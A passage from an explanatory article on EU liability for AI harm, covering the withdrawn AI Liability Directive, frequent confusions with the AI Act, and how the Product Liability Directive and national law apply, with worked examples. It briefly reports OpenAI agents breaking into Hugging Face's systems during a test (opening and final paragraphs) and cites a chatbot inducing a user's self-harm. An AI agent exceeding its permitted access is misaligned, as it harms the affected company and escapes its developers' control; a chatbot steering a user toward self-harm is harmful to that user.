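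Her comparison describes strict liability, which the 2022 proposal did not include. The Product Liability Directive already extends strict liability to software, within certain limits. The proposal's disclosure rules for high-risk systems would also have been of limited use against agents like those that entered Hugging Face, because an agent built on a general-purpose model does not automatically count as high-risk. Supporters who want to deal with such incidents therefore need a new text.

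On 24 July 2025, eight days after the Commission approved the withdrawal, Parliament published a study it had commissioned. The study found that neither the Product Liability Directive nor the AI Liability Directive dealt adequately with high-risk AI. Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high-risk AI systems* reports that the study called for a separate strict liability law instead.

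Arba Kokalari of Sweden, who had helped lead Parliament's work on the Digital Omnibus, replied for the centre-right that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act, parts of which did not yet apply. She said more regulation would hold European developers back while American and Chinese competitors moved ahead. Her argument concerns preventing harm and the burden of regulation, so it does not resolve Benifei's objection that fines punish a company without compensating its victims.

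In February 2025, Schwab argued that lawmakers should first see how the AI Act works. This argument is harder to dismiss, because liability rules that rely on breaches of the Act are difficult to design before anyone has applied its duties. But Schwab wanted to return to the question after two years, and because of the Digital Omnibus, the duties for high-risk systems will not yet apply in early 2027. If lawmakers wait for evidence of how those duties work, a new proposal could be years away.

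The subject has also come up among the liberals, whose member Hahn dismissed the directive in 2025. On 10 November 2026 their group in Parliament publicised a seminar, *When AI chatbots harm children, who is responsible?* (2026), on gaps in the laws that protect children online. The seminar does not commit the group to any position, but the Social Democrats and Greens are unlikely to win a majority for new liability rules without some liberal or centre-right votes.

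None of these steps, from the first pause to the debate of October 2026, changed the text of the AI Act. To bring liability rules back, the Commission would have to make a new proposal, and Parliament and the Council would have to start over.

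## How the two are confused, and which rules cover AI damage instead

Treating the AI Liability Directive as part of the AI Act is one of at least five mistakes people make about the directive. Clear published examples are hard to find, and nobody seems to have measured how common the mistake is. Confusion with the Product Liability Directive is easier to document, and it matters more to victims because that directive is law.

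### Five mistakes

An article on the 2022 proposal in Tech Monitor, a technology news site, comes closest to claiming that the directive is part of the AI Act. Its web address includes the words "artificial intelligence act damages law", and the text refers to a "new amendment" without naming the law being amended. But it also quotes an analyst who treats the AI Act as a separate law. ITPro made a smaller error in February 2025, when it wrote that the directive was "originally tabled alongside the EU AI Act", although the Commission had proposed the Act 17 months before the directive.

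The AI Act does not itself entitle victims to compensation, though some people think it does. A breach of the Act can, however, help a victim prove a claim under another law. Timelex's *AI liability in the EU*, a law firm's guide from before the Act's adoption, does not make this mistake but overstates the effect of a breach, saying that it "automatically" creates liability for damages. Even under the AI Liability Directive, victims would have had to prove their damage and meet the national conditions for fault.

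The Commission did not repeal or change any part of the AI Act when it withdrew the directive. A separate law, the Digital Omnibus, adopted the following year, postponed some of the Act's duties. The two events are easy to confuse because the Commission justified both as simplification, and news reports such as Stanciuc's mention them together.

Others believe that the AI Liability Directive is in force, or that lawmakers at least agreed on it. In December 2023, lawmakers reached a deal on the Product Liability Directive, but an autumn 2024 post on Inside Privacy, the blog of the law firm Covington & Burling, states that they had informally agreed on the text of the AI Liability Directive that month. The firm later added a note about the withdrawal but left the sentence unchanged, so a reader could conclude that the Commission had withdrawn a text lawmakers had already agreed on.

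People also mistake the AI Liability Directive for the Product Liability Directive. Axios (2023) correctly described two directives but called one of them the "AI Product Liability Directive", which is not the name of either. Tech Monitor wrote that the AI Liability Directive covered unsafe products, including software and the digital services they need to work, but those fall under the Product Liability Directive. The confusion continued after the proposal was withdrawn. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a French article from October, correctly identifies the Product Liability Directive by its number, but the web address of its English version uses the name "EU AI liability directive" for that law.

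### Where the confusion comes from

The names are an obvious cause of the confusion. "AI liability directive" naturally describes any directive that makes companies liable for AI, and the Product Liability Directive is the one that actually does so. The Commission also proposed the two directives on the same day, as a liability package, with similar rules on disclosure and presumptions.

The link with the AI Act was just as close. In its *Questions & Answers* (2022), the European Commission called the AI Act and the AI Liability Directive "two sides of the same coin" and said they used the same definitions and the same distinction between high-risk and other systems. The directive itself mentioned the AI Act on almost every page.

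The phrase "part of" probably causes the most confusion. The German text of the proposal, published by the Bundestag, describes it as "Teil eines Maßnahmenpakets", part of a package of measures. In its 2024 analysis, the European Commission called the two liability proposals part of its coordinated approach to AI, "together with the AI Act". Both descriptions are accurate, but shortening "part of the EU's AI package" to "part of the EU's AI law" introduces an error.

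### What the Product Liability Directive covers

Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a person injured by a defective AI product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Software counts as a product, whether it is built into a machine or supplied on its own. The main exception is free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

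Several companies may be liable for the same defect. In the European Commission's example, an AI system in a smartphone makes the battery explode. The victim could sue the phone's manufacturer, the developer of the AI system or the developer of the general-purpose model inside it, without having to find out why the system produced that output. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer can be liable. According to a guide published by Chambers, a legal directory, a company also counts as a manufacturer if it sells someone else's AI under its own brand or substantially modifies the product without authorisation.

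Manufacturers remain responsible after the sale for as long as they control the product. They can be liable for a faulty update or for failing to supply a security update (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*). This matters for AI products because their makers often change them remotely.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data. Bloomberg Law's *EU’s New Rules Clarify AI Liability for Consumer Damages* gives the example of a chatbot that induces a user to harm themselves. Victims can also claim financial losses that result from this damage, such as wages lost during recovery. They cannot claim for property or data used only for work, or for money lost without any injury or damage. As an example of this last limit, ActuIA cites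 JPMorgan Chase's October 2026 warning that customers who give an AI agent their login details must bear any resulting losses themselves.

#### Disclosure and presumptions

Victims must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but Articles 9 and 10 make this easier. Under Article 9, a claimant who shows that their claim is plausible can have the court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court can also require the defendant to present it in an understandable form. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's overview, a company may therefore have to sort and compile its evidence rather than hand over raw files.

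Under Article 10, the court must presume that the product was defective in any of these cases:

- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaches mandatory safety requirements that are intended to protect against the risk of the damage the victim suffered.
- The damage results from an obvious malfunction during reasonably foreseeable use.

If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that kind of defect, the court must also presume the causal link. If victims still face excessive difficulties in proving a defect, a causal link or both after disclosure, especially because of technical complexity, they need only show that what they cannot prove is likely, and the court must presume it. The defendant can rebut all these presumptions.

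These rules are more generous to an injured consumer than the AI Liability Directive would have been. Under that proposal, the claimant usually had to prove a breach of duty, whereas Article 10 sometimes lets the claimant rely on a presumption that the product was defective. Article 9 allows disclosure orders for every kind of AI product, while the withdrawn proposal allowed them only for high-risk systems.

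The presumption about safety requirements gives the AI Act a role in compensation cases. If a high-risk medical system falls short of the Act's accuracy standard and a patient is hurt, the patient could use the breach to have the system presumed defective, and the manufacturer would have to prove otherwise. But the Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, so the first claimants will have to rely on other safety rules, such as those for medical devices.

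#### When the new rules start

The directive covers only products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, regardless of when the accident happens. The date in the original text was 9 December, which would have left products marketed on that day outside both the old directive and the new one. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May. If a robot sold in 2025 injures someone in 2028, the victim can use only the national laws based on the 1985 directive. Those laws also impose strict liability, but without the new disclosure rules and presumptions, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether they cover software sold on its own.

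Member states have until 9 December 2026 to transpose the directive, and many will be late. According to Reed Smith, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

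Delay matters because a directive does not by itself create duties for private companies, so an Austrian victim could not rely on it directly against a manufacturer. Austrian courts would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows, and the victim might be able to claim compensation from the state for transposing the directive late.

National laws will also differ after transposition, although the directive aims for full harmonisation. Most countries with draft or finished laws, but not Finland, let manufacturers escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence could matter for AI because developers may argue that nobody could have foreseen how a system would behave. Finland and Sweden also use less demanding wording for the "excessive difficulties" a victim must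 face, which Reed Smith thinks may conflict with the directive.

### National fault-based law

National fault-based liability law covers the cases that the Product Liability Directive leaves out. It applies to anyone who acted wrongly, including a company that merely uses an AI system, and it may cover kinds of damage for which a manufacturer is not strictly liable. Without the AI Liability Directive, victims rely on each country's ordinary rules of evidence.

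In Germany, the main provision is section 823 of the Civil Code. Its first paragraph requires anyone who intentionally or negligently injures another person's body, health, property or similar rights to pay compensation. The second adds liability for breaching a law intended to protect others. Wilmer's lecture slides, *KI-Haftungsfragen*, put a question mark beside this second route for AI. German courts would have to decide for each duty in the AI Act whether it is meant to protect individuals.

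Wilmer's slides also include questions about what counts as careful use of AI, such as whether it is enough that a system makes fewer mistakes than people do, and whether the user must always bear the risk of its autonomy. If courts accepted the lower error rate as sufficient, a victim of one of the remaining errors could lose even after proving that the AI caused the damage. The AI Liability Directive would not have answered these questions either, because it would not have changed national concepts of fault.

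Some laws make it easier for victims to claim compensation than an ordinary fault rule would. French law makes whoever controls an object liable for the damage it causes, even without fault, although an AI system's autonomy may make it harder to determine who controls it. Under EU equality law, once claimants establish facts that suggest discrimination, the defendant must prove that there was none. Outside employment, this rule applies mainly to race and sex.

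### The cleaning robot and two variations

In an example from the European Commission, a street-cleaning robot hits a stroller and hurts the child inside. This is a relatively easy case for the victim. The AI Act gives the family no compensation, but the child has a claim against the manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive if the robot was defective. Driving into a visible stroller on an ordinary pavement is arguably an obvious malfunction, so the court may presume that the robot was defective.

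The case is harder if the robot worked as designed but the cleaning company ignored the manufacturer's instructions, perhaps by sending it into a crowded playground. The manufacturer may then owe nothing, and the parents would have to sue the cleaning company under national fault-based law. They would need the company's records to show where it sent the robot and why. The Product Liability Directive does not help them get those records, because the cleaning company is not the manufacturer. The AI Liability Directive could have helped them prove that the company's mistake caused the robot's behaviour and, if the robot was high-risk, get the records.

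If the robot damages a car that belongs to a small business or the police, the owner cannot claim under the Product Liability Directive, even if the robot was defective, because only natural persons can. The owner may still have a claim under national law, but must usually prove fault. The AI Liability Directive would have covered the owner.

Discrimination causes harm without an accident. In another of the Commission's examples, an insurer's AI system charges a customer too much for life insurance because of flawed training data. The customer has lost money but suffered no injury, so the Product Liability Directive does not apply. She could sue the system's provider for its faulty training or, if the insurer had entered incorrect data about her, the insurer. She would need to know which data was wrong to choose between them, and a disclosure order could have given her that kind of evidence.

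| Harm | Product Liability Directive | National law today | What the AI Liability Directive would have added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective robot injures a child | Claim against the manufacturer, without fault | Claim against anyone at fault | Little, if the claim against the manufacturer succeeds |
| Cleaning company misuses a sound robot, which injures a child | Probably no claim | Claim against the cleaning company | Help in linking the misuse to the robot's behaviour, and disclosure if it was high-risk |
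| Robot damages a business's car | No claim | Claim against anyone at fault | The same help |
| AI discriminates in pricing life insurance | No claim | Claim under discrimination or fault-based law | Disclosure of evidence, and help in linking bad data to the price |

The Product Liability Directive also excludes violations of privacy, honour and the right to one's own image. The European Commission gives the example of software that wrongly flags a student as having used AI to write a paper. The student may lose access to a course without suffering any damage that the directive covers.

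### Is existing law enough?

*Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a July 2025 study for the European Parliament by the legal scholar Andrea Bertolini, called for a strict liability law for high-risk AI. Bertolini wanted a single operator to be responsible to the victim.

This would spare victims from having to find the right defendant, which can be the hardest part when several companies have built and run a system. It would also help where the user is at fault and the product is sound. But a law limited to high-risk systems would not cover some harmful ones, such as the Commission's software for pricing car insurance. Strict liability is also awkward for systems that reject people by design, as Hacker pointed out.

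Parliament's research service concluded in September 2024 that the AI Liability Directive was still needed alongside the new product liability rules. It wanted the directive to cover discrimination, violations of fundamental rights, damage to professional property and purely financial losses, according to Inside Privacy. These are largely the gaps that the robot and insurance examples show. The research service went much further by including harm to sustainability, such as higher energy and water consumption, though it is hard to see which individual could claim for that.

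Peter van der Putten, who directs an AI lab at the software company Pegasystems and teaches at Leiden University, took the opposite view. He told ITPro that existing rules could resolve some of the disputes the directive might have brought to court, and that claimants would probably have lost others anyway. Mathilde Adjutor of the Computer & Communications Industry Association told Axios in 2023 that the reforms could raise insurance costs for software companies. Her group represents companies that would have to pay, but the cost still matters, and customers would bear part of it.

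Supporters of the directive reply that it would have imposed no new requirements on how AI systems are designed. Simmons & Simmons' *AI Liability Directive: Why the EU needs it* makes this argument and cites a Commission figure that 85% of products and services sold in the EU's internal market are already insured. That figure does not show what insurance against AI claims would cost, since insurers have little experience with such claims.

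Van der Putten's argument is strongest for physical injuries caused by defective products, where victims will soon have stronger rights than the 2022 proposal offered. It is much weaker for businesses and for people who suffer discrimination or lose money. They may have a right to compensation, but they often need evidence that the other side holds to prove their claim. Nobody knows how many good claims fail for that reason, because victims who cannot find evidence rarely sue.

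AI agents make the gap for businesses more pressing. If an agent broke into a European company's systems during a developer's internal test, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, the company could not use the Product Liability Directive, because it is not a natural person and the developer might not yet have put the agent on the market. Stanciuc reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Until lawmakers adopt such a framework, the hacked company would have to show under national law that the developer tested the agent carelessly.
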